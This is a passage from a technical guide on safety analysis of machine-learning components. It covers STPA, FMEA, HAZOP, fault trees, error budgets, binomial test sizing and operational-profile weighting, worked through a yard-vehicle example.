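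The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks whether there are circumstances in which it would be dangerous to:

- withhold it;
- give it;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard it leads to. A description for the yard might read, "The control program stops the brake command too soon while a person stands directly in front of the bumper, so the vehicle moves towards somebody within its stopping distance."

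In the last step, the team looks for scenarios in which this could happen. Suppose the camera can't see the ground within 1.5 metres of the bumper. A worker walks in front of the vehicle, the detector marks them, and the vehicle stops. The worker then steps closer to read a label on its front and disappears from the image. The detector correctly marks nobody, the control program correctly finds the visible path empty, and the vehicle sets off, with only the bumper left to stop it. No part has failed and no flow has deviated from the design, so neither an FMEA nor a HAZOP would lead the team directly to this scenario. The new constraint is that after stopping for a person, the vehicle must stay still until the detector has detected the person leaving or the supervisor has checked.

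The analysis also covers people and organisations, including problems that more training images won't solve. For example, the supervisor might fail to stop the vehicle when ice forms, perhaps because the supervisor's window faces the sunny side of the yard or because the company counts every stop against the shift's target.

The team learns little from STPA about why the detector makes errors. An analyst would record that the feedback about people may be wrong, but none of the four steps would lead the analyst to causes such as crouching people or poor labels. The result also depends on the diagram. If the team leaves out the dispatcher who tells lorry drivers when to get out of their cabs, it will never examine the dispatcher's instructions.

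Learning enough about the system to draw the diagram also takes time. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems. For a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, they relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. For an insulin controller that learns by trial and error, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For image generators used in storyboarding, they conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

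The list then grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions and 80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios. By this arithmetic, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, not exponentially as they warn. Even so, reviewing 320 scenarios at five minutes each would take nearly 27 hours.

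### Evidence on which method works best

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident), but not HAZOP. The researchers randomly assigned 21 University of Stuttgart students, mostly in master's programmes, to three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. Each task included two hours of training and two hours of analysis. The researchers counted the safety requirements in each group's final report.

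| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of all types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.021 for STPA against FMEA, 0.001 for STPA against fault trees and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees. STPA also took the students significantly longer than either of the other methods, which doesn't support the claim by Leveson and her co-author John Thomas that it needs less time and fewer resources than the older methods. However, the students reported slightly more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA.

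Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of existing items that a method finds. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the total counted a requirement once for each method that produced it. If so, the row shows each method's share of the combined output. Either way, nobody knows how many requirements all three groups missed. There were only nine reports, written by students with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems contained a learned component.

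In the experiment, STPA reports lacked, on average, 30% of the types of requirement found across the three methods. This gives some reason to doubt that STPA covers all the causes that classical methods reveal and more, a view that *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* says many hold. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 comparison on an aircraft wheel brake, in which STPA revealed hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted. Leveson led that comparison, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

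The evidence is too thin for a ranking, and the methods start from such different places that a team can sensibly combine them.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Missing, wrong or late data between parts | Designs that are unsafe even when they work as intended | The data flows are clear and the team has a few days |
| FMEA | Causes of failure inside the data, model and interfaces | Interactions, and one cause that defeats two safeguards | The component team has to plan its tests and repairs |
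| STPA | Unsafe decisions by software, people and organisations | Detailed reasons for the model's errors | People share control with the system, or several controllers interact |

For the yard vehicle, a reasonable plan is a short STPA by the vehicle's maker, followed by a HAZOP of the component's data flows and an FMEA of the most important failures. A component team from another company may not know the control structure, so it should ask the maker for its list of unsafe control actions before starting.

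### Help from language models

Hong and colleagues argue that most software teams skip hazard analysis because it takes too long and needs expertise they don't have, and that language models can reduce both problems. They object to the common excuse that nobody could have anticipated a harm, because developers often haven't tried to. As an example, they analysed an assistant that recommends hiking trails. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, they listed 20 groups with an interest in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two US dollars. One hazard the researchers say they wouldn't have thought of was that the assistant might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

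Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure how many of the 1,159 hazards were sensible or how many the model missed. A long list also creates work. They explored safeguards for only three of the 50 merged hazards, and people still had to judge which suggestions were relevant and affordable.

To measure GPT-4o's accuracy, Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave it a control diagram of an aircraft braking system, with losses and hazards from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. Of 50 loss scenarios, they judged 49 correct and useful and none incorrect. These results are much better than those of two earlier studies, in which at most about half of the outputs were correct.

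The figure for loss scenarios is too high, though. The handbook's list included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards, such as a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues define an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system or its environment, yet the annotators marked all 22 as useful. By that definition, up to 44% of the scenarios were incorrect. The handbook is also public, so its examples may have been in the model's training data.

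*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test from industry, based on 3,000 cases in which certified engineers had analysed a car that accelerates or drives without the driver intending it. It reports how nine models, including GPT-5.5, performed on 1,000 of these cases. A language model graded the written answers against the engineers' own, and its grades agreed closely with those of experts on a sample of 180. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the malfunction leads to danger in the particular traffic situation was 0.2. The models tended to leave out the circumstances that made the situation dangerous, which are the most important part of a hazard analysis.

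Wu and colleagues also measured how often the models dismissed a serious case. Among the cases that engineers had assigned one of the automotive safety levels, the models rated 14.9% as needing none. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, they rated 41% this way. Newer models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume that an answer is safer because it comes with a longer explanation.

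The tool itself can also be a source of risk. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI safety-analysis tools as a class. The hazards they found included unlogged model calls, results attributed to the wrong model version, reports released with unresolved errors, and doctored system descriptions that steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for running such a tool, in addition to 21 rules for the analyses it writes. They then had the tool analyse its own design. With a pair of strong models, the analysis recovered all eight operating rules and 18 of the 21 analysis rules. With a weaker pair, it recovered only three and 12. A team that switches to a cheaper, weaker model could therefore lose much of the analysis without noticing, because the report would look just as complete.

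Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping combinations, but the model also writes the list of controllers. If it leaves out a controller, such as the yard supervisor, there will be no empty slots to show the omission. In tests with models from five vendors, the number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 to 183. Tetteh and colleagues also report that one of their early results, a jump to full coverage of the rules, disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. A team should run such a tool more than once before relying on its list.

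None of these studies measures the share of a real system's hazards that a tool misses. A team can estimate this roughly by having two groups analyse the same system separately. Suppose one group finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both groups are likely to miss obscure hazards. A language model that works from the first group's diagram can't serve as the second group, because it will inherit the diagram's omissions.

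### Signs of a poor analysis

A reviewer can often spot a weak analysis by reading the column of causes. If every entry concerns the network, the team has ignored the rest of the system. The yard vehicle can also hit somebody because of a loose cable, a dirty lens, or a supervisor under pressure to finish a shift.

Another bad sign is an entry that ends at "misclassification", because a tester can't tell from it which images to collect and an engineer can't tell what to change. A better entry gives the tester the posture, light level and length of lapse to test for: "In light between 20 and 50 lux, the detector fails to mark a crouching person for a second or more as the vehicle approaches. Few training images show this posture in low light. The control program does not brake, and the vehicle may hit the person."

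The analysis should also cover everyone the team listed as affected when it stated the intended use. Teams often consider only the customer, which in the yard is the company that runs the vehicle. The models in Wu and colleagues' test were very good at naming people at risk, so asking a model who is missing from the list is an easy check, though somebody still has to work out how each person could be harmed.

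The last sign is an old date on the risk assessment. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at one research institute and found that risk assessment was often of a "done-once-and-forget type". One interviewee described a lengthy privacy assessment, which Lu and colleagues considered insufficient for a system that keeps learning. The sample is small and consists mainly of researchers, so practice in companies may differ. But conventional engineering has the same problem. Shefa and Topcu point out that a safety analysis is accurate only for the version of the design that the engineers examined.

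The team should therefore record the model version on the analysis and decide in advance what will reopen it. Good reasons include retraining, a new camera, a supplier's change of language model, a wider operating domain, any near miss and a change in people's behaviour. If workers do start stepping out in front of the vehicle, for example, the team's figure of two encounters an hour is out of date.

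## Turning a limit on harm into an error limit for the component

The yard's limit of one serious injury per 100,000 operating hours applies to the whole vehicle, so the team that trains the detector can't test against it directly. But they can count how many people the detector misses. They therefore need an error limit, which is the largest failure probability the component may have while keeping the system within its acceptable risk. Engineers usually derive this limit from a fault tree.

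### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one unwanted event, such as a serious injury, and branches down through logic gates to the failures that could cause it. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, so engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, so engineers can estimate its probability by adding theirs when they are small. If one safeguard fails once in 100 demands and another, independently, once in 50, both fail once in 5,000 (0.01 × 0.02), and at least one fails about three times in 100.

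The tree's branches come from the hazard analysis. A single entry in a HAZOP can have several causes and consequences, so Dong and colleagues first write out each hazard as a chain of events. For their underwater vehicle, one chain starts with misclassifying an object and ends with failing to keep a safe distance from the equipment. Each chain becomes one path in the tree. Engineers can then work up the tree from known failure rates to the rate of harm, or down it from a limit on harm to a limit for each part.

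### The yard vehicle's error limit

In the yard, an AND gate joins four events: a person enters the vehicle's path, the camera system misses them, the bumper fails to stop the vehicle, and the encounter ends in serious injury. People enter the path twice an hour. If p is the chance that the component misses a person, the injury rate just meets the limit when

2 × p × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00001 injuries per hour,

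which gives

p = 0.00001 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.001.

The component may therefore miss at most one person per 1,000 encounters. The early version of the detector misses exactly that many, so it would meet the limit with no margin.

This calculation assigns the whole allowance to missed people. The vehicle could also injure somebody if its brakes fail, and an OR gate near the top of the tree would add that risk to the total. If brake failures accounted for a fifth of the allowance, the error limit would drop to 0.0008, or one person in 1,250. The yard's engineers leave brake failures out because they believe them to be very rare, and a reviewer should ask for the evidence.

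*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls this division of an allowance risk budgeting. For a car's emergency braking system, it proposes a total of one failure per billion operating hours, a figure borrowed from aerospace, and divides this among the ways the system can fail. It weights each failure probability by how often the car meets the relevant conditions. This weighting can hide a risk concentrated in one condition. The early detector stays within the yard's limit on average, but after dark it misses 0.55% of people, so the night shift faces 5.5 times the acceptable injury rate. To prevent this, the team has to set a limit for each condition as well as for the average.

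### When one cause defeats both safeguards

The most doubtful number in the yard's calculation is the bumper's failure rate of one in 100. The manufacturer measured it over all kinds of demands, but the calculation needs the rate in encounters where the camera has missed somebody. The two rates are equal only if the camera and the bumper fail independently.

Suppose they don't, because rain blurs the camera's view and also gets into the bumper's pressure sensor. If the bumper fails in 20% of the encounters the camera misses, the injury rate is

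2 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0002 per hour,

which is twenty times the limit. A vehicle running 5,000 hours a year would seriously injure about one person a year, instead of one in 20 years. To bring the rate back within the limit, the detector could miss only one person in 20,000.

Separate tests of the two safeguards would not reveal this common-cause failure. For example, 3% of encounters might happen in rain close to the permitted 10 mm an hour, and the bumper might fail in 25% of those encounters and 0.26% of the others, or one in 100 overall. If the camera makes 80% of its misses in the same rain, the bumper fails in about 0.8 × 25% = 20% of the encounters the camera misses. The detector's developers could still correctly report one miss in 1,000, and the bumper's manufacturer one failure in 100. Finding the problem requires testing the two together in the rain.

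Engineers can show a common cause that defeats both safeguards as a separate event in the tree. An OR gate then joins it to the case in which each safeguard fails for its own reasons. A standard method, applied to language models in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), assigns a fixed share of the more reliable part's failures to the common cause. With a share of 20%, the yard's common cause defeats both safeguards in 0.0002 of encounters, while separate failures coincide in only 0.000008. Buying a bumper with fewer failures of its own would therefore barely reduce the risk.

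A team that knows nothing about how its safeguards fail together can still calculate a safe limit by assuming the worst case, in which the bumper always fails when the camera does. The error limit is then 0.00001 / (2 × 0.5), or one missed person in 100,000, the same as for a vehicle with no bumper.

### Agents built on the same model

Many teams have one language-model agent check the work of another, often with both running on the same model. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents without evidence that they fail independently. They base this warning on an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), with 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. Fixed rules, rather than another model, determined whether each agent had failed.

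In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran on the same Mistral model. One failed on 39.4% of these missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

The handoff may explain part of this, since an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. But agents that worked on the same missions without seeing each other's output also tended to fail together. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association, but choosing one from a different vendor did not consistently weaken it further. Even with models from two vendors, both agents failed on 33% of missions, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent. Some missions are probably hard for any current model, which makes difficulty a shared cause of failure.

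Suppose a customer service assistant answers 4,000 refund questions a month, and the company accepts that two customers a month may lose money through wrong answers. A checking agent missed 25% of the errors that testers planted, and half of the customers who receive a wrong answer lose money. The assistant can then be wrong in at most 2 / (4,000 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.4% of answers, or one in 250. If the checker runs on the same model and misses 90% of the assistant's own mistakes, the limit falls to one in 900. Planted errors are therefore a poor test of a checker, and testers should use errors that the assistant actually made.

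The step that combines several agents' answers also belongs in the tree, under an OR gate, because the system fails whenever that step fails. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard statements from web pages and took a majority vote. The vote's only wrong result came after a server error removed one model's answer, leaving two that had to agree. Their failure model had no branch for that situation.

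### From missed images to missed people

The yard's error limit applies to encounters, but developers usually score a detector image by image. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) connects the two in four steps and demonstrates the method on a self-driving car with a laser scanner that produces ten frames a second.

1. Describe a hazardous scenario. In their example, the car is travelling at up to 40 km/h and must brake for a stopped car ahead.
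2. Work out which pattern of misperceptions would cause a crash. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Simulation showed that losing the brakes for another 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could be enough for a collision. The dangerous pattern is therefore at least 14 missed frames during one approach.
3. List the conditions that make misperceptions more likely, and estimate how common they are. Salay and colleagues chose crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, which made up 3.5% of the data.
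4. Measure the error rate per frame in each condition, counting only errors that belong to the dangerous pattern. Here that means missing the car directly ahead. A missed cyclist on the pavement doesn't count in this scenario.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 0.00001 in ordinary scenes and 0.002 in crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how common each condition is gives about one dangerous pattern per 10,000 approaches.

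Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of that figure, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the test included only 67 crowded frames and so the allowance for sampling error was large. If more testing brought the crowded figure down to 6.7% as well, the total would fall to less than an eighth of its current value without any change to the detector.

Salay and colleagues' final result, a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, applies to a single frame. A developer who read it as a rate per hour would understate the limit by a factor of 36,000. They assume one approach to a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h this means 80 approaches an hour and, at the limit, a crash about every 125 hours. The true rate could be far lower, because they assume that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash.

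Counting only dangerous errors also means taking distance into account. Suppose the yard vehicle, fully loaded on wet paving, needs 9 metres to stop from 15 km/h. If somebody is standing 10 metres ahead, the detector has about a quarter of a second left to mark them. If they are 200 metres ahead, it has about 46 seconds, so missing them in one image makes no difference as long as it marks them in a later one.

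Most misses on the road are harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several detectors on a public driving dataset and found that 70% to 84% of the objects they missed were in a "safe" zone, judged by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. Counting all the other misses as dangerous would still overstate the danger, since about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were off the vehicle's path.

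The harm from a perception failure also depends on the driving situation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that the same probability of failure does more damage on the open road than at intersections when the car is driving fast, but more damage at intersections when it is driving slowly. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends that a specification give the detection range, timing and permitted uncertainty for each scenario. In the yard, a mark that arrives too late for the vehicle to stop should count as a miss.

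### An example from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a model requirement from an aircraft's safety target. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. When the component confirms a sign, the system warns the pilots. Because the pilots also watch for signs, the safety assessment treats a faulty warning as a minor failure and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

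An earlier study of the same system used a fault tree to set a limit of 0.0004 missed signs per flight. Aircraft encounter two signs per flight on average, so Pai uses half that limit, 0.0002 per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. This leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection, in which the network processes 12 images. The component confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses are enough to defeat it. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the chance of seven or more misses is

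P = Σ C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the budget of 0.0002 when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where P is only about 0.00005. So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, where they rely on a strict development process to keep errors out. Pai argues that a trained network can still have a failure probability, even though it always gives the same answer for the same image, because the images vary. The probability is the chance that the next image is one the network gets wrong. This argument is sound, but the probability holds only for a particular operational profile. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and concedes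 that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Errors that persist from image to image

Pai calculates as if errors in different images were independent, and so do Salay and colleagues. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, and a network that misses a crouching worker in one image will probably miss the same worker in the next. If an airport has 100 signs, and the network misses ten of them in every image and never misses the other 90, it errs on 10% of images, which Pai's requirement allows. But the component then misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the budget.

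Pai accepts that the images aren't independent but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. The team must then test the component on real image sequences against every requirement, including the budget for missed signs. This answers the objection if the team runs that test. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the budget by construction, but the airport example shows that this is wrong for the per-image requirement on its own.

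Salay and colleagues deal with the problem by allowing a different formula for each condition. Errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but a car with an unusual reflective surface looks unusual throughout the approach. If the component misses such a car in one frame, it will probably miss it in all later frames too, and they concede that their calculation doesn't hold in this case. The chance of a dangerous pattern is then close to the single-frame miss rate of 6.7%, which is nearly 6,000 times the figure they calculated for ordinary scenes.

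The yard team can avoid the conversion by recording whole encounters and counting the people the component misses. This takes much more data, because a video with 1,000 images of the same worker counts as one encounter.

### Where the inputs come from

Another objection is that teams often have no data for their inputs and make them up, so the error limit is a guess that looks like a measurement. For example, Dong and colleagues wanted to base their underwater vehicle's safety target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but warned that there might not be enough data on it.

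Dong and colleagues recommend recalculating the tree with different inputs to see which ones matter. For the yard, changing one input at a time gives these limits:

| Change | Error limit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| People enter the path four times an hour, not twice | 1 in 2,000 |
| Every encounter that neither safeguard stops causes serious injury, not half | 1 in 2,000 |
| The acceptable rate is one injury per million hours, not per 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
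| The bumper fails in 20% of the encounters the camera misses, not 1% | 1 in 20,000 |

The share of encounters that end in serious injury is already set at 50%, so an error in that figure can at most double the risk, while an error about the bumper could raise it a hundredfold. If the team can run only one study, it should test the bumper and the camera together.

A team can also use ranges instead of single numbers, as Tunctürk and colleagues do. Suppose the yard's engineers are sure only that people enter the path one to four times an hour, that the bumper fails in 0.5% to 5% of the encounters the camera misses, and that 30% to 80% of unstopped encounters cause serious injury. The error limit then lies between one in 150 and one in 16,000. With such a wide range, the team has to either design for the strictest limit or measure the inputs, a choice that a single made-up number for each input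 would have hidden.

Neither remedy helps if the tree is missing a branch, because leaving out a cause of harm amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Salay and colleagues set aside part of the budget for scenarios nobody has listed. They suggest basing the size of that part on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US catalogue of situations leading to crashes doesn't cover. That figure comes from human drivers, though, and automated vehicles may crash in situations that people handle easily.

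### Harms that don't fit a fault tree

A fault tree needs a definite event at the top, and unfairness often isn't one. If a hiring tool rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, the harm lies in the difference between the groups, and each rejection may look defensible on its own. The harm also needn't come from a chain of failing parts, because the tool may be working exactly as its developers intended. Dong and colleagues derive component limits only for requirements that engineers can quantify.

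When unfairness means that some groups face more physical danger than others, the tree still works if the team applies it to each group separately. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of encounters in the yard, and the detector misses 5% of them but only 0.05% of everybody else. The overall miss rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or just under the 0.1% limit, so the detector passes. But it misses wheelchair users 50 times as often as that limit allows, so it would fail a separate limit of one in 1,000 for them.

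For the hiring tool, the team has to take its limit from discrimination law or from an explicit decision about how large a difference is acceptable. It can then test the component against that limit as it would against any other.

Deliberate attacks are also difficult to account for, because a failure probability per demand applies to inputs drawn from the operational profile, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which the component fails. A tree can still show which safeguards an attacker would have to defeat, but multiplying their ordinary failure rates would greatly understate the risk.

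## Estimating how often the component fails

The yard vehicle's detector must miss no more than one person in 1,000 encounters. The team has to estimate the true miss rate from the number of people the detector misses in a test, and a bad detector can look good if the test happens to include mostly easy encounters. So the test has to be large enough that a bad detector is unlikely to pass by luck, and its encounters have to resemble those in the yard.

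The team also has to define a miss before it starts. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a failure definition, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same. The yard team counts late marks as misses, but this still leaves borderline cases. For example, a mark might appear in time but vanish for half a second while the vehicle is braking. If the team watches the video before deciding whether this counts as a miss, it will probably decide in the detector's favour.

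### How large the test must be

The simplest model treats each encounter like the toss of a weighted coin. The detector misses each person with the same probability p, and a miss in one encounter doesn't make a miss in another more likely. The chance of k misses in n encounters is then binomial:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For a test without a miss, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, would get through such a test with probability 0.999ⁿ. The team chooses n so that this happens at most 5% of the time:

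n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

A run of 2,995 independent encounters without a miss shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the limit of 0.001. Dividing three by the limit gives approximately the number of encounters needed. At two encounters an hour, the test takes about 1,500 operating hours, or nearly 16 weeks for a vehicle that runs 5,000 hours a year.

If the detector misses somebody, the team needs more encounters to support the same limit.

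| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to support 0.001 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

Suppose the detector misses three people in 3,000 encounters. The best estimate of its miss rate is 0.001, exactly the limit, but the upper confidence bound is about 0.0026. If the true rate were that high, the vehicle would seriously injure somebody about once every eight years instead of once every 20. Readers can't see this possibility if the developer reports only the estimate.

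The 95% means that the test would pass at most one in 20 detectors whose miss rate is at or above the limit. It doesn't mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, the team has to state how likely it thought each miss rate was before the test. If it considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would need 2,994 encounters without a miss, which is almost the same answer. But hardly anyone would believe that of a detector that has already done well in simulation, and a more favourable starting belief would shorten the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a cautious way to calculate the chance. The assessor states only the beliefs that earlier evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable conclusion that any starting belief consistent with them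 would give.

A test that allows no misses can also reject detectors that meet the limit. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Even at 0.0001, the chance is only 74%. A team that expects its detector to be just inside the limit should plan a longer test that permits a few misses.

The team has to choose the length of the test in advance, though. Suppose it plans 2,995 encounters, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Testing one version after another raises the risk further. If ten versions are at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, even with fresh encounters each time. If the developers reuse the same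 recordings, they will also start to tune the detector to them.

The calculation depends most on the word "independent". Suppose the 3,000 encounters involve only 100 workers, with 30 encounters each. If the detector has trouble with one worker's dark jacket, it will have trouble with it repeatedly. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent encounters as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of encounters per worker and ρ measures how alike the results for one worker are, from 0 for no more alike than other results to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are worth 3,000 / 3.9, or about 770. Without a miss, they would support a limit of only about 0.004. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, because every result is the same. It has to use the misses of earlier versions, or reduce the problem by recording more people in more kinds of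 clothing.

### Weighting by the operational profile

A miss rate is meaningful only for a particular operational profile, so the yard team first divides encounters into a few conditions. Suppose it has retrained the detector, and the new version gives these results. Rain makes no measurable difference during the day, so the team counts rainy daytime encounters as day.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to overall rate |
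|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |
| Dry night | 8% | 0.002 | 0.00016 |
| Night rain | 2% | 0.03 | 0.00060 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00094 |

The overall rate is just inside the limit, but night rain accounts for 64% of it despite making up only 2% of encounters. The detector breaks the limit once night rain exceeds 2.2% of encounters. If the share of night rain doubles to 4% and the share of daytime encounters falls by the same amount, the overall rate rises to about 0.0015. Retraining has also raised the detector's overall miss rate at night from 0.55% to 0.76%.

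The team would have to know the share of night rain very precisely to rely on such a small margin. Suppose it logged 500 encounters and ten were in night rain. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to nearly 4%, so the team can't tell from this log whether the detector meets the limit. Logging takes little work, because the team needs only the time, a rain gauge and a count of people, and nobody has to label images. But the log should cover a whole year. If night rain makes up 2% of encounters on average but 6% in November, the miss rate that month is about 0.0021, more than twice the limit.

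Most encounters in a random test also come from conditions where the detector rarely fails. Of 3,000 randomly chosen encounters, about 60 would be in night rain. The team can instead test about 1,940 encounters by day, 540 on dry nights and 520 in night rain, then weight the three miss rates by the operational profile. With the rates in the table, this reduces the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.00055 to 0.00036. A random test would need about 7,100 encounters to be as precise. The gain depends on correct weights, because an error in the share of night rain biases the overall estimate no matter how many encounters the team tests.

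If the team sets a separate limit of 0.001 for night rain, waiting for encounters isn't practical. There are two encounters an hour and 2% of them happen in night rain, so collecting 2,995 would take about 75,000 hours, or 15 years. The team has to stage them, perhaps with dummies or with people behind a barrier, and then justify treating staged encounters like real ones.

For a language model, the conditions are much harder to list. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that a profile would have to cover combinations of intents, languages, levels of expertise, document types and other circumstances. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of the questions a company received resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the expected score would be 87%. With an even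 split, it would be 73%. Changing the assumed mix in the evaluation also changed the model's estimated reliability substantially, though those mixes were illustrative rather than measured. A company with an existing help desk has a better starting point because it can sample old questions, but customers may ask a chatbot things they would never have asked a person.

### A reliability model with thousands of cells

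Three conditions are a coarse description of everything a camera can see. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposed dividing the inputs into far smaller pieces, because ordinary accuracy testing needs a very large sample to support a claim of high reliability. Dong and colleagues extended the model. They demonstrate it on a deliberately simple problem in which each input is a point in a square, and a point might stand for a red or green traffic light. The model has four steps:

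1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, the distances between points with different labels suggest cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell. Dong and colleagues place a small smooth bump over each data point and add up the bumps, so cells near many points get a high probability.
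3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by testing the classifier on random points inside it.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use, add the results, and carry the uncertainty through to the total.

The central formula is the same weighted average as in the yard:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where λ is the probability of misclassifying a random input, Opᵢ the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the error rate in that cell. The difference lies in the third step. From one labelled example, the team gets a whole neighbourhood of test cases without paying anyone to label them. The estimate therefore reflects whether the classifier changes its answer when an input changes slightly, which a plain accuracy score does not.

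The method's weak point is how it handles cells without data. Dong and colleagues have no label for such a cell, so they run the classifier on random points in it and treat the most common prediction as correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout the cell, its estimated error rate there is zero. With two possible labels, the estimated error rate for an empty cell can't exceed 50%.

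For the yard, this would hide the failure that the hazard analysis found. If the network marks nobody in any of the cells for crouching people in low light, a vote would label those cells as containing nobody. Dong and colleagues concede that the vote is a strong assumption where the classifier does very badly, and suggest paying people to label such cells. They treat cells with conflicting labels much more cautiously, setting the error rate to 100%.

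Their results give some reason to think that the problem matters in practice.
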